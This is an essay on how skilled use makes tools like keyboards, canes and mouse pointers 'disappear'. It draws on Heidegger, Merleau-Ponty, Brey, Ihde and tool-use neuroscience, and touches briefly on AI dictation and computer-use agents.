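# Transparent tools and the typist's keyboard: how skilled use makes an interface disappear, and whether it could for an artificial agent

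## How a tool disappears in use and reappears when it fails

In the philosophy of tools, a tool is transparent when a person uses it without attending to it. Someone who types well thinks about what their letter says, such as whether "regret" is too strong a word or whether the second paragraph repeats the first, and hardly notices the keys. A beginner typing the same letter spends much of the time looking for keys.

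Most later work starts from descriptions by two twentieth-century philosophers. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), described the use of a hammer, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, writing in the 1940s, described a blind man's cane and a typist's keyboard. Interface designers have since come to treat the disappearance of technology from experience as a mark of good design, as Wheeler recounts in *The reappearing tool* (2018). Some philosophers of mind have made it a condition for counting a tool as part of its user's mind, but Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that condition in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. We can now also ask whether tools could disappear in this way for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, pointer and keyboard.

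A tool is transparent when its user's attention goes through it to the job, as through a window pane. This is unrelated to the other common use of "transparency", which means that outsiders can inspect how a system works. Tool transparency comes in two kinds, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion. A tool is functionally transparent when the user works with it fluently and devotes no attention or control to the tool itself, whatever the use feels like. It is phenomenally transparent when it is absent from the foreground of the user's conscious experience. The two usually occur together, but not always. If the space bar has gone slightly stiff, a typist's thumb may press harder to compensate without the typist noticing. The typist then uses some control on the key but doesn't experience doing so. And if something with no experience at all could use a tool fluently,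 the tool would be functionally transparent to it, but the question of phenomenal transparency wouldn't apply.

Either kind can come in degrees. *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty* (Brey, 2000) reports that the philosopher of technology Don Ihde treats glasses and hearing aids as only partly transparent to their wearers.

### Equipment and what it is for

In section 15 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger asks what human beings (*Dasein*, in his term) meet first in daily life, before they do any theorising. His answer is *Zeug*, a German word close to "gear" or "stuff", which his translators John Macquarrie and Edward Robinson render as "equipment". Someone who opens a door, for example, uses the latch. He rejects the more obvious answer, "things", because he thinks it already assumes a theory. Anyone who starts from things goes on to find substance, matter and extension, and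 then has to add usefulness back as a "value" somehow attached to the thing, which explains very little.

For Heidegger, equipment is always something *in order to* do something, and no item of equipment can be what it is alone. A pen is for writing only where there is also ink and something to write on. His example is a desk, and his list runs from the inkstand and pen through the lamp to the windows, the doors and the room. It doesn't include a typewriter, a machine he later wrote about with some hostility. He says we encounter the room first, as somewhere to live, and single items show up only within that arrangement. He calls the tie between items an assignment or reference.

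The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose commentary *Being-in-the-World* (1991) did much to shape how English-speaking readers understood the book, concludes from this claim that a chimpanzee reaching for a banana with a stick isn't using equipment. The stick has a purpose, but it refers to no other equipment. He makes a similar point about chairs. The description "a portable seat for one" fits a chair but also a bicycle seat, so to know what a chair is, one has to know how it goes with tables and with the rest of what people do around them.

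The references also lead well beyond the desk. In section 18 Heidegger follows them from the hammer to hammering, to fastening something, to protection against bad weather, and finally to shelter for Dasein. The chain ends with the person who is sheltered, because a person isn't equipment for some further job. Heidegger calls this end point the "for-the-sake-of-which". Blattner warns in *Some Terminology in Being and Time* against mistaking it for a goal, because Heidegger means something one never completes, like being a student or being a mother. In the letter example, the key is for typing, the typing is for the letter, the letter might be for patching up a quarrel, and the writer does all this for the sake of being somebody's friend.

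### Practical sight and withdrawal

According to Heidegger, people get to know equipment as equipment by using it. Hammering reveals a hammer's readiness-to-hand, its being as something to use, which no one can find by examining its outward appearance, however closely. The more a person uses the hammer instead of staring at it, the more they encounter it as the thing it is.

Use still has its own kind of sight, which Heidegger calls circumspection (*Umsicht*). The translators point out that the first syllable of the German word can mean both "around" and "in order to". Typists see in this way when they glance up, notice that the page is nearly full and shorten the last sentence. They see the page as the room left for what they still have to say. Dreyfus quotes an example from one of Heidegger's lecture courses, in which people who come into the lecture room find their way around the seats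 and the doorknob without trouble, though they don't apprehend them as objects of thought.

Most of the later literature relies on Heidegger's claim that what is ready-to-hand must "withdraw" in order to be ready-to-hand "quite authentically". Our everyday dealings dwell on the work, meaning the thing being made, and not on the tools. A shoemaker intent on a shoe still encounters the whole network along with it, since the shoe refers to leather and thread, the leather to hides and animals, and the finished shoe to whoever will wear it.

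Heidegger uses "withdraw" as a technical term, which doesn't imply that the hammer does anything. "Must" is harder to interpret, and readers disagree about how to take it. It makes withdrawal a condition of the tool's fully being what it is, which is a stronger claim than that people tend to forget about their tools.

### Three ways a keyboard comes back into view

In Section 16, Heidegger turns to breakdown, a disturbance of use that makes the tool noticeable again. He calls equipment in this state unready-to-hand. People still encounter it as equipment, but it is faulty, missing or in the way. All three cases can occur with a keyboard.

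A typist is halfway through a letter when the E key stops working. The typist notices because "the" appears on the screen as "th", not from inspecting the keyboard. The keyboard has become what Heidegger calls *conspicuous*. For a moment it is just a piece of plastic with a certain look, and he adds that it had this side all along. But the typist soon starts thinking about how to get it repaired, and so is already treating it as equipment again.

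If somebody has borrowed the keyboard, the typist finds the screen, the cursor and the half-written letter all in working order but useless. Heidegger calls these remaining things *obtrusive*, not the missing keyboard. He thinks that the more urgent the letter is, the more they lose the character of equipment, until they seem to be mere objects that the typist can only stare at.

In the remaining case the keyboard is present and works. The typist has printed the letter and wants to sign it, but the keyboard is taking up the only free space on the desk. It is *obstinate*, meaning that it stands in the way of what the typist cares about and they have to deal with it first.

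When this happens, the typist notices more than the keyboard. While things go well, nobody observes the references that tie a tool to its purpose. In Joan Stambaugh's translation of Heidegger, they are "there" in our "heedful adjustment" to them. A reference becomes explicit when something disturbs it. With the E gone, the typist sees what the key was for, and with it the letter, the friend and the last post. In Heidegger's image, the whole workshop lights up as something the worker had in view all along but never focused on.

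Heidegger calls a thing present-at-hand when it is regarded as a mere object with properties, apart from any use. All three disturbances bring out that side of a thing, but a broken keyboard is still not present-at-hand, because it is broken only in relation to typing. Dreyfus gives the example of a faulty radio. Its electrons still obey the laws of nature, and careful listening could never establish that the static is a fault unless the listener wanted to hear the programme.

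The same difference can appear in a single sentence, such as "the hammer is heavy." A carpenter who says this may mean that the hammer is too heavy for this job, while a physicist means that it has a certain weight and presses on whatever lies beneath it. Being too heavy is not a property of the hammer alone, because it depends on the job. Likewise, "these keys are too stiff for me tonight" describes unready-to-hand equipment, and "each key takes sixty grams of force" describes something present-at-hand. A person has to look at the thing in a new way to move from one to the other. A breakdown can prompt this change, but so can curiosity or the job of testing new equipment.

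Dreyfus turns the three disturbances into a scale. A malfunction hardly interrupts use, a temporary breakdown (the obstinate case) forces the person into deliberate effort, and a total breakdown (the obtrusive case) opens the way to detached theory. This ordering swaps the last two of Heidegger's cases, and Dreyfus admits giving the middle stage more importance than the immediate text warrants. The scale is useful for experiments because it yields graded predictions, but it is a reconstruction of Heidegger's account.

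Dreyfus also used the distinction against the artificial intelligence of the 1960s and 1970s, which stored knowledge as lists of logical propositions. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, imagine such a system recording that a hammer weighs 22 ounces, is made of steel, is partly blue and can drive nails. This might do for a hammer that someone is contemplating, but someone hammering usually has none of these facts in mind, so Dreyfus argued that programs built this way would never succeed. As Dotov and colleagues note, his argument depends on Heidegger's description being correct. It isn't obvious what kind of description it is, or therefore what would make it correct.

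### Awareness or mode of being

On one reading, withdrawal is a change in the user's awareness. Dreyfus says that equipment in use tends to "disappear", and that we aren't aware of it as having any characteristics. He adds that a user absorbed in an activity has awareness but no self-awareness, a claim that later became central to his account of expertise. Dotov and colleagues give the version that cognitive science adopted, in which people "see through" the hammer to the task until it fails. In their experiment, a computer mouse malfunctions in the middle of a game, and they look for the shift of attention that this version predicts.

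Heidegger's text gives plenty of support for reading a tool's withdrawal as its going unnoticed. Right after the sentence about withdrawal, he turns to what our dealings dwell on, which sounds like a statement about where attention goes. In section 16 he speaks of a concern that uses things "without noticing them explicitly", and of an article so obviously present that nobody noticed it until it went missing. His names for the three disturbances all describe something forcing itself on our notice. If breakdown means that a tool becomes noticeable, it is natural to infer that withdrawal meant it went unnoticed.

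Dreyfus counts circumspection as a form of awareness, an openness to the situation, and he denies that the absorbed carpenter behaves like a robot. The reading is therefore milder than people sometimes think. The typist is aware of a great deal, but not of the keys as objects with features.

On the other reading, withdrawal belongs to the kind of being that equipment has, which Heidegger calls readiness-to-hand. Towards the end of section 15, he warns that readiness-to-hand is not "merely a way of taking them", as though people first met bare objects and then gave them a "subjective colouring". He says it is how entities are defined as they are in themselves. In section 16, he says "inconspicuousness" is a negative word for a positive character of the ready-to-hand, its "holding itself in". In section 18, he says that a thing's involvement in some activity settles what it is for that thing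 to be, and he contrasts this with an ontical assertion, an ordinary factual statement about a particular entity.

If this is right, an attention experiment can't test Heidegger's thesis. Such an experiment measures whether a certain person was attending to a certain tool at a certain moment, whereas the thesis would be about what makes something a tool. Similarly, a collector who admires a banknote's engraving doesn't refute the claim that it is money because of its role in buying and selling. A keyboard is still a tool for writing even when the typist watches every key.

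Harman (2002), in *Tool-being*, takes this line of thought about as far as it can go. He argues that withdrawal is a fact about objects themselves, in which neither human practice nor human awareness has a special part. Heidegger's phrase "in themselves" gives this reading some support, but it is hard to reconcile with section 18, where every chain of references runs back to Dasein. It seems fairer to treat Harman's thesis as a metaphysics of his own that starts from Heidegger.

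Dreyfus doesn't fit neatly on the awareness side either. He quotes the passage about "holding itself in" and defends it against Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, who objected that the same thing can serve one person as one piece of equipment and another person as quite a different one, so its use can't belong to what it is. Dreyfus replies on Heidegger's behalf that nobody can make equipment intelligible by starting from neutral objects and adding subjective uses, which is a claim about being. The pure awareness reading belongs more to the scientists who borrowed from Dreyfus than to Dreyfus himself. Dotov and colleagues are open about the borrowing. They follow the "analytic" interpretation because no other has had any influence in the cognitive sciences, "whether or not it is the best way to understand Heidegger". They grant that psychology can't test Heidegger's concepts directly, but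 present their results as showing that he was right about the transition from ready-to-hand to unready-to-hand. These two statements are consistent only if they tested a prediction they had drawn from him themselves.

Philosophers disagree about whether cognitive science can legitimately borrow from Heidegger. Matthew Ratcliffe holds that there can be no cognitive science of Dasein. Wheeler replies in *Naturalizing Dasein* (2012), "oh yes there can!" Masís, in *Naturalizing Dasein. Aporias of the Neo-Heideggerian Approach in Cognitive Science*, objects that an approach like Wheeler's has to discard Heidegger's opposition to naturalism and his transcendental concern with what makes experience of a world possible.

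The mode-of-being reading better captures what Heidegger wanted to establish, since his warning in section 15 is hard to read any other way. But facts about attention still matter to his argument. He reaches his claim about being by describing what people do when they use things, an analysis he says supplies a "phenomenal basis", and he mostly describes what people notice and fail to notice. If skilled workers in general kept a close watch on their tools all day, keyboards would still be for writing, but it would be false that everyday dealings dwell on the work and not on the tools. Heidegger would then have lost his main reason for thinking that withdrawal has anything to do with being equipment. So an experiment on attention might remove some of the support for his ontology, though it could not confirm it.

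### What withdraws, from whom, and how to tell

The single key, the layout of the keyboard, the movements of the fingers and the pointer on the screen may each withdraw from a typist's attention, but there is no reason to assume that they all do so together. Heidegger would add the references that link them, since he holds that a tool stays inconspicuous only as long as the world around it also goes unnoticed.

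It also matters who or what the tool withdraws from. Brey points out the puzzle that once people get used to an artefact they wear or wield, they often don't seem to be conscious of it, yet their skilled use shows that they have detailed information about it, such as where it is. So a typist might be unable to report anything about the keys while some process that steers the fingers keeps exact track of them. On the awareness reading, those keys have withdrawn. Whether they are functionally transparent depends on how much control the tracking takes. On Harman's view, the question of who or what the tool withdraws from hardly arises.

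The simplest way to tell whether the keyboard has disappeared for a typist is to ask. But the question itself draws attention to the keys, and Dreyfus suspects that when people say what they were doing a moment ago, they may be rationalising after the fact. The other way is to disturb the tool and watch what changes. This shows attention moving to the tool once something has gone wrong, but how much was on it before has to be inferred. Dotov and colleagues call their own test implicit for a related reason. They measured a drop in performance on a second task and took it as a sign that attention had moved to the mouse. Asking also works only if the user's reports accurately reflect what happened during use, which is doubtful for people and would have to be shown for any other kind of user.

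## The blind man's cane and the typist's keyboard in Merleau-Ponty

Unlike Heidegger, who wrote a good deal about the hammer but very little about the body that uses it, Merleau-Ponty began from the body. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he discusses tools only to work out what people acquire when they acquire a habit, and the relevant passages fill a few pages of a long book. Brey calls them a "proto-theory". "Habit" translates the French *habitude*, but Brey thinks "skill" is more accurate, and it does suit the examples better.

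Merleau-Ponty's first example is a woman with a feather in her hat. She keeps the feather clear of anything that might break it without working anything out, because she senses where it is much as people sense where their hands are. His second is a driver who turns into a narrow lane and sees that the car will fit without comparing their widths, just as people walk through a door without comparing it with their shoulders. The woman and the driver experience the hat and the car as needing a certain amount of room, rather than as things of a certain size, and the lane looks wide enough or too narrow.

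A blind man's cane changes in a similar way. Someone new to a cane tries it on a few objects and after a while has it "in hand" and can tell what is within its reach. According to Merleau-Ponty, the tip has then become a sensitive zone and the man no longer perceives the cane for itself. Merleau-Ponty adds that the man is aware of the cane's length, if at all, through the position of objects, and does not work out their position from its length.

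Merleau-Ponty says that someone who gets used to an object like the blind man's cane either moves into it or makes it share in the bulk of their own body. This is incorporation, in which a person takes a thing into their body schema through practice. The body schema is a person's practical, mostly unreflective grasp of where their body is and what it can do. The 1962 English translation calls it the "body image", which Brey thinks is misleading because Merleau-Ponty isn't describing an image.

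Incorporation differs somewhat from what Heidegger meant by withdrawal. When the woman ducks under a branch, she isn't using the feather in her hat to do a task, so she has no work to attend to instead of the feather. People take account of the feather, the car and the cane from the inside, as they do an elbow. Brey points out that a nail being hammered or a door being opened is different, because it remains something a person acts on.

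### Neither a chain of reflexes nor a list of positions

Merleau-Ponty rejects two familiar theories of habit. According to the reflex theory, practice ties each stimulus to a movement, so that seeing an E makes the left middle finger move. According to the stored-knowledge theory, the skilled person knows a set of facts, such as the position of every key, and applies them too fast to notice. The first theory is an instance of what he calls empiricism and the second of what he calls intellectualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* presents his whole early philosophy as an attempt to escape both.

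In *The Structure of Behavior* (1942), he had already argued against Pavlov's reflex theory that learning produces a general aptitude for situations of a certain type, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* explains. In the later book he adds that a person with a habit may respond to quite different situations with quite different limbs. Handwriting illustrates this, although he doesn't use the example here. We write on paper mostly with the fingers and wrist, and on a blackboard mostly with the shoulder and elbow, yet the writing still looks like the same person's. A reflex that linked one stimulus to one set of muscles wouldn't carry over from paper to blackboard.

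Merleau-Ponty uses the typist to argue against the idea that typing relies on stored knowledge of the keyboard. He says one can know how to type without being able to indicate where the letters are. If so, typing can't consist in consulting that information. He also describes neurological patients who can say exactly what movement the doctor wants and can picture it, but who touch an ear and an eye when they meant to touch an ear and the nose. Having the right description of a movement evidently isn't enough to produce it.

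Merleau-Ponty uses the organist to argue against both theories at once. An experienced organist needs only about an hour's practice to play an unfamiliar organ with more or fewer keyboards than his own and with the stops (the controls that select which pipes sound) in different places. An hour is too short for him to replace one set of conditioned reflexes with another. A defender of reflexes could say that the old ones form a system, which adjusts as a whole. Merleau-Ponty anticipates this reply and says it gives up the theory, since the separate reactions would then depend on the player's grasp of the entire instrument.

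On whether the skill is stored knowledge, Merleau-Ponty points to what the organist does in his hour of practice. The organist sits on the bench, works the pedals, pulls out the stops, and takes the measure of the organ with his body. He settles into it as people settle into a house, rather than acting like someone drawing up a plan. In both the rehearsal and the concert, each stop is for him a way to get a certain musical effect, and its position is simply where he can get that effect.

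The organist example is stronger evidence against the reflex theory than against the idea that skill is stored knowledge. The point about speed is good, and the only obvious way to save the reflex theory from it changes the theory. But how someone behaves during an hour of practice doesn't reveal what they are storing. People learn where things are in a new kitchen without drawing a plan of it, and an hour is plenty of time to learn where some stops and pedals are. Visiting organists also commonly write their choice of stops into the score, which looks a lot like keeping a record of positions. Merleau-Ponty has the story second-hand, from a book on habit by Jacques Chevalier, and introduces it with "it is said".

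The example may also depend on which features of the instrument change. The notes run in the same order on every organ keyboard, so the player's fingering carries over and only the reach and the controls are new. But a typist who moves from an English keyboard to a French one finds A where Q used to be and Z where W used to be, and may still type "qnd" for "and" long after the first hour. If typists settled into a keyboard as a whole, one would expect them to adapt to this one faster. A habit seems to transfer easily to a new size or distance and less easily to a new order, which is roughly what one would predict if the typist had learned particular movements for particular letters.

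### Knowledge in the hands

Merleau-Ponty describes habit as "knowledge in our hands", which he distinguishes from both ordinary knowledge and automatic reflex. It is available only when the body makes an effort, and nobody can translate it into a statement of positions. A typist knows where the letters are the way people know where their own limbs are.

This rests on a distinction between two kinds of space. In measured space, everything has a position, and a ruler can measure the distance between any two points. Bodily space is organised by what a person can do. People told to touch their knee bring a hand to it by the shortest path, without first locating the hand and the knee and plotting a route between them. Brey gives the example of an open hand and a fist. One could describe the difference by the distance from each fingertip to the palm, but the person whose hand it is knows it as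 clenching and opening.

Merleau-Ponty's main evidence that grasping and pointing can be separate abilities is the case of Schneider, who had been wounded in the back of the head by a shell splinter. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb studied him. With his eyes shut, Schneider couldn't point to a part of his body when the doctors asked him to, but if a mosquito stung him, his hand went straight to the place. He could also take out a handkerchief and blow his nose, and he made wallets for a living at about three quarters of a normal worker's speed. Merleau-Ponty concludes that a person can know a place on the body well enough to grasp it without being able to point to it. Neuropsychologists have since disputed the reliability of the original reports on Schneider, so the distinction shouldn't rest on this case alone.

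In the sentence that later writers quote most, Merleau-Ponty says that an intention guides the typist's movements but "does not posit the keys as objective locations". To posit something is to set it before oneself as an object. A typist who means to write "regret" intends the word, and the R and the E are part of that intention only as stages on the way, like the points a hand passes through when reaching for the knee. Merleau-Ponty also says that the learner "literally incorporates the space of the keyboard" into bodily space. When the typist sits down, a space for movement opens under the hands, and the typist plays out the text in it.

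Merleau-Ponty may well be right that typists don't experience the keys as places. Psychologists have tested whether typists can say where the keys are. But he also seems to deny that anything in the typist represents the keys, which is less plausible. He calls it "mythological" to suppose that seeing a letter awakens a representation of the letter, which awakens a representation of the movement. Yet a fast typist's fingers land on keys about two centimetres apart, so some process must be keeping track of the keys. He could answer that keeping track needn't involve representing, but then he would have to explain how else it happens. He more or less admits this when he writes that "the whole question" is how the look of a word can call up a style of movement without the typist having to spell out either, and he leaves the question unanswered.

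So his description supports phenomenal transparency but doesn't settle functional transparency, since a typist may be spending control on the keys without knowing it.

### Perceiving through a cane, acting through a keyboard

The cane was an old example by 1945. The Stoics compared the air between the eye and a visible object to a stick. Willard McCarty, in a 2004 query to the Humanist Discussion Group titled *the blind man's cane*, wondered whether they were the example's source, and listed Sartre, Simone Weil and Michael Polanyi among the twentieth-century writers who took it up. Descartes made it famous in his *Optics* of 1637, where he used the moving cane as a simple analogy for light, as Hayhoe (2020) notes in *The cult of the born completely blind man, revisited*. On his account, light reaches the eye as the resistance of a stone reaches the hand through a stick, instantly and without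 any copy of the stone travelling. The idea that the blind see with their hands, which influenced thinking about blindness for several centuries, goes back to this passage, according to the book chapter *Seeing with the Hands*.

Later in the *Optics*, Descartes gives his blind man two sticks whose far ends meet at a point. The man doesn't know how long the sticks are, but he can tell where the point is from the distance between his hands and the angle of each stick, by a kind of natural geometry. Merleau-Ponty rejects this picture. He says that with a familiar cane, the world of things to be felt begins at the tip, and the man perceives with the cane instead of perceiving the cane itself. Habit "relieves us of this very task" of reading the pressures on the palm as signs of the cane's position, and the cane's position as a sign of something in the world, rather than only speeding the reading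 up. Merleau-Ponty evidently kept returning to his argument with Descartes, as the *Optics* was lying open on his desk when he died in 1961.

Michael Polanyi gave a more cautious account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Someone using a probe for the first time feels it press against the fingers and palm. With practice, they feel its point touching the objects they are exploring. Polanyi says that we then attend *from* the pressures in the hand *to* the far end of the probe. We are still aware of the pressures, but only in a subsidiary way, as signs of what is at the other end. Merleau-Ponty says that the pressures are "no longer given". Polanyi's version seems better, because it explains why a cane user can notice at once that the handle is loose. It also fits tools that nobody perceives with. His own example is a hammer, and a typist similarly attends from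 the keys to the sentence.

Ihde built a general category out of such cases. In what he calls an embodiment relation, a person perceives the world through a technology and hardly notices the technology itself. Glasses, telescopes, hearing aids, dentists' probes and canes all fit. But Ihde also includes the hammer and borrows the feathered hat and the car from Merleau-Ponty, and Brey argues that these don't satisfy the definition. A hammer does transmit some feeling of the surface, but it is for hitting things. The woman in the hat tries to keep her feather from touching anything, so she is hardly using it to explore her surroundings. A driver may feel potholes through the car, but not the walls on either side of a gap, and feeling the potholes doesn't help the driver get through it.

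Brey's solution is to return to the body schema and ask which abilities a person exercises through a thing. Some things serve perception, and these are the ones Ihde's definition covers. Others serve movement, and their embodiment is either navigational or interactive. In navigational embodiment, a thing makes the body bigger or changes its shape as it moves about, as a hat, a car, a rucksack or a plank on the shoulder does. In interactive embodiment, a person uses a thing to act on the world, and Brey's examples are the pen, the hammer, the trumpet and the typewriter. In his account, the key and the typebar it drives become an extension of the finger, which marks the paper through them.

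Brey allows for mixed cases such as the cane, which its user both finds things with and steers between them. Perception begins at the end that touches the world. A keyboard is nearly all interactive. The typist feels the give of the key and the small jolt when it reaches the bottom, but these sensations carry no information about the letter, which appears elsewhere and which the typist sees, if at all. The closest of Brey's examples is the airbrush, whose user never touches the canvas. If a cane sent no resistance back to the hand, its user could no longer feel the pavement through it, whereas a typist on a keyboard with no feel would probably type worse but could still see the words on the screen as plainly as before.

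The body also takes over something different in each case. With the cane, it takes over a reach of a metre or so beyond the arm. With the keyboard, Merleau-Ponty says, it takes over the keyboard's *space*, an arrangement of places that is there for the hands when they rest on the keys and of no use when they reach for a cup of coffee. The window pane, the usual image for a transparent tool, therefore suits the cane much better than the keyboard, because nobody feels or sees the world through a keyboard. If the keyboard becomes transparent, it does so in the way one's own fingers are, as something one acts with and need not think about.

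The mouse pointer complicates this further, though neither Merleau-Ponty nor Brey discusses it. In a footnote, Brey describes people who fly radio-controlled aeroplanes. They act skilfully through the plane, but it seems to stay separate from their bodies, as a second point from which things are near or far. He says the same of video games. Moving a pointer across a screen is presumably similar, so a computer user who is completely at home with the keyboard and the mouse may be at home with them in different ways.

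The cane and keyboard examples concern experience and skill. Whether the brain treats a tool as part of the body is a separate question that needs laboratory evidence.

### The blind man as a sighted philosopher's invention

Disability scholars have objected that the man with the cane is nobody in particular. Georgina Kleege, a blind writer, calls him the Hypothetical Blind Man, a prop that sighted theorists use to show how important sight is and "to elicit a frisson of awe and pity". *Is There a Bat in Your Bias* (2019), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes that phrase with approval. Leigh, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, argues that Sartre and Merleau-Ponty both write in language that privileges sight. If their claims about existence depend on that language, they will fail to account for what blindness is like. Merleau-Ponty does say that the cane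 has become "analogous to a gaze", and he later explains the gaze by comparing it to the cane.

Part of the objection is factual. A cane mostly detects obstacles and gives its user little picture of their surroundings. The user may have to judge from the sound, a tap or a thud, whether an obstacle is a rock or a tree root. In many situations the user listens to the cane as much as they feel with it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that touch has moved out to the tip. The cane is also a social object, and other people react to seeing it by stepping aside or by seizing its owner's arm. Merleau-Ponty leaves all of this out. Some critics add that he confuses a device that extends what a body can do with one that has become part of the body.

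His footnotes count against him too. He takes the hat from the neurologist Henry Head, the car from an article on aphasia and movement by A. A. Grünbaum, and the organist from Chevalier. For the cane he cites nobody, and he quotes no one who uses one. (He cites nobody for the typist either, although he may well have watched one.)

One could reply on Merleau-Ponty's behalf that his theory of habit doesn't need the blind man, since the examples of the driver and the organist are enough to support it and neither is an object of pity. According to *The Epistemological Significance of Blindness in Plato's Republic*, blind scholars in disability studies describe developing new skills and new functional relationships with things, including the cane. This makes it likely that something happens between practised users and their canes that deserves a description. But it doesn't show that Merleau-Ponty's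 description is correct, and he would have done well to ask blind people about pressure and sound. The cane is best treated as an illustration of his theory, not as evidence for it.

### Heidegger's complaint about the typewriter

In the winter of 1942 to 1943, while Merleau-Ponty was working on his book, Heidegger gave a lecture course at Freiburg on the Greek philosopher Parmenides and digressed to discuss typewriters. He told his students that human beings act through the hand, and that the hand and the word together distinguish them. He thought the two belong together in handwriting, and that the typewriter tears writing away from the hand and reduces the word to a means of communication. He said it also hides the writer's handwriting and character, so that everybody looks the same. He accepted the machine for copying or preserving what someone had already written, but thought people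 were losing something without properly noticing it.

That last point makes the lectures awkward for anyone who admires the disappearance of the keyboard. On Heidegger's view, a typist who has completely incorporated the keys may be worse off for it, because someone who never notices the machine has no occasion to ask what it has changed.

The course appeared in print only in 1982, two decades after Merleau-Ponty's death, so he never had the chance to answer it. He would surely have pointed out that people type with their hands. He also held that the body makes itself instruments when its natural means fall short of what a person wants to express, and on that view a typewriter is no more foreign to the word than a pen is. Heidegger's list of equipment in 1927 began with the inkstand and the pen, which every writer has to learn to use. So typing can't differ from handwriting merely because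 it uses a device.

But a pen stroke keeps something of the movement that made it, such as its pressure, slant and speed, whereas a computer keyboard produces the same E however the finger comes down. This may have little to do with the rank of the word, and plenty of good poems began on a typewriter. Still, two tools can be equally transparent to their users and leave very different traces of them in the work, a difference that Heidegger noticed and the idea of incorporation misses.

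### A keyboard one writes through, a partner one talks to

Heidegger also disliked dictating into a machine, a practice that may now displace typing. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that typing became the standard way of working only because computers needed someone to enter text one character at a time, and that AI systems that understand speech remove this need. Hua expects the keyboard to decline as handwriting did but survive where it has particular advantages: in shared offices and libraries, in code and legal markup where single characters matter, and among people who are deaf or have speech impairments. In the middle scenario of three, the change takes place between 2035 and 2045.

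Hua treats the keyboard as a case of Ihde's embodiment relation, in which the person and the tool face the world together, written in Ihde's notation as (Human–Keyboard)→World. Brey's criticism means this needs amending, since typists act through their keyboards but don't perceive through them. The amendment doesn't weaken Hua's argument. An AI that takes dictation and produces the document stands in what Ihde called an alterity relation, in which a person deals with a technology as with another party and speaks "with, not through" it. Hua writes this as Human→(AI–World), with the person facing a combination of machine and world. The person then has to read what comes back and decide whether it is what they meant.

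The argument treats as one two changes that can happen separately, the move from keys to voice and the move from writing a text to asking for one. Hua describes a "light-edit mode", in which the user dictates continuous prose and the software mainly transcribes and tidies it. There is no obvious reason why that kind of dictation couldn't become as transparent as typing, since speech is the most practised skill most people have, and someone dictating a letter to a friend can have their mind on the friend. Conversely, someone who types a request for a letter to a chatbot may find the keyboard as transparent as ever, yet they have the relationship with the chatbot that Hua describes. So the tool becomes a partner because the user delegates the writing, not because they speak. Hua partly recognises this, remarking that executives dictated to secretaries for most of a century and that the machine's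 composing is the new element.

Hua expects a further stage, in which users stop noticing the partner too. Doctors at the Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, tried software that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. Hua reports that eye contact rose from 69.6 to 77.1 per cent of consultation time, in a single deployment without a control group. During appointments, the doctors had no keyboard to use and spoke only to the patient. But they also spent more time on records after hours than before, because they had to review and correct the notes.

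## Whether the nervous system treats a tool as part of the body

In the 1911 lecture that introduced the woman with the feather, Head and a colleague suggested that the brain's model of the body can include any object that matters to a person's movements. Researchers have since used this idea to predict how picking up a tool should change a person's brain, movements or reaction times.

Most of these experiments measure peripersonal space, the zone close around the body in which the brain combines touch with nearby sights and sounds, rather than the body schema itself. If a rake becomes part of the arm, the zone around the arm should reach to the end of the rake. That is a reasonable prediction, but the zone might also grow for reasons unrelated to where the body ends.

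### Monkeys with rakes

Some neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex fire both when something touches the hand and when the monkey sees something approach the hand. Each of these neurons has two receptive fields, or areas where a stimulus can make it fire: a patch of skin and a region of visible space around that patch. The visible region moves with the hand and stays in place when only the eyes move. Experimenters map it by moving a small object around in front of the monkey and marking the object's position whenever the neuron fires.

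Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura trained macaques to pull in food with a rake in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996). After a monkey had used the rake, the visual receptive fields of the neurons expanded to cover the rake's whole length, or all the space the monkey could now reach. They didn't expand when the monkey only held the rake.

A later experiment by the same laboratory comes closer to computer use. Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues (2001), in *Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons*, trained four monkeys to retrieve food while watching their hands only on a live video screen. They recorded 261 neurons that responded to both touch and sight. Of the 227 whose visual field surrounded the real hand, 62 also fired when an object approached the hand on the screen. In the one monkey recorded throughout training, no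 neuron responded to the on-screen hand in this way until the animal had mastered the task, on the thirteenth day.

The experimenters then blacked out the picture except for a bright spot at the tip of the rake, which they compare to a cursor. In nine of the 18 neurons they tested this way, the visual field moved to the spot. An identical spot that didn't follow the monkey's movements had no effect on the neuron they describe in detail.

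If this holds for people, it is more relevant to the mouse pointer than to the keyboard. A pointer follows the hand, but a text cursor moves one space whichever finger presses a key, so nothing on the screen copies the typist's movements. The rake also extended the monkeys' reach, which a keyboard doesn't do for a typist.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the original experiment shows incorporation. It used only two monkeys, and small muscle contractions, which nobody recorded, could have contributed to the neurons' visual responses. Those responses to a moving piece of food also disappeared when the experimenters substituted something inedible, so the neurons may have been responding to the prospect of eating. The cursor-like spot doesn't rule out this explanation, because it marked where the monkey could get hold of food.

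### Sounds near the hand, the cane and the screen

Researchers can't usually record from single neurons in people, so they measure reaction times. A participant responds as fast as possible to a touch on the hand while ignoring a sound. People respond faster when the sound comes from near the hand, so the experimenter can move the sound to estimate how far the zone around the hand extends.

In *Extended Multisensory Space in Blind Cane Users* (2007), Serino, Bassolino and colleagues tested whether sounds helped people respond to a touch on the hand. They compared sighted people with blind people who walked with a cane. At first, only sounds near the hand helped the sighted participants. After brief training with a cane, sounds at its far end helped too, but this effect had gone by the next day, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. As soon as the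 eight blind participants held a cane, a sound at its far end combined with the touch more strongly than a sound near the hand did. When they held a short handle instead, the area where sounds had the stronger effect shrank back to the space around the hand.

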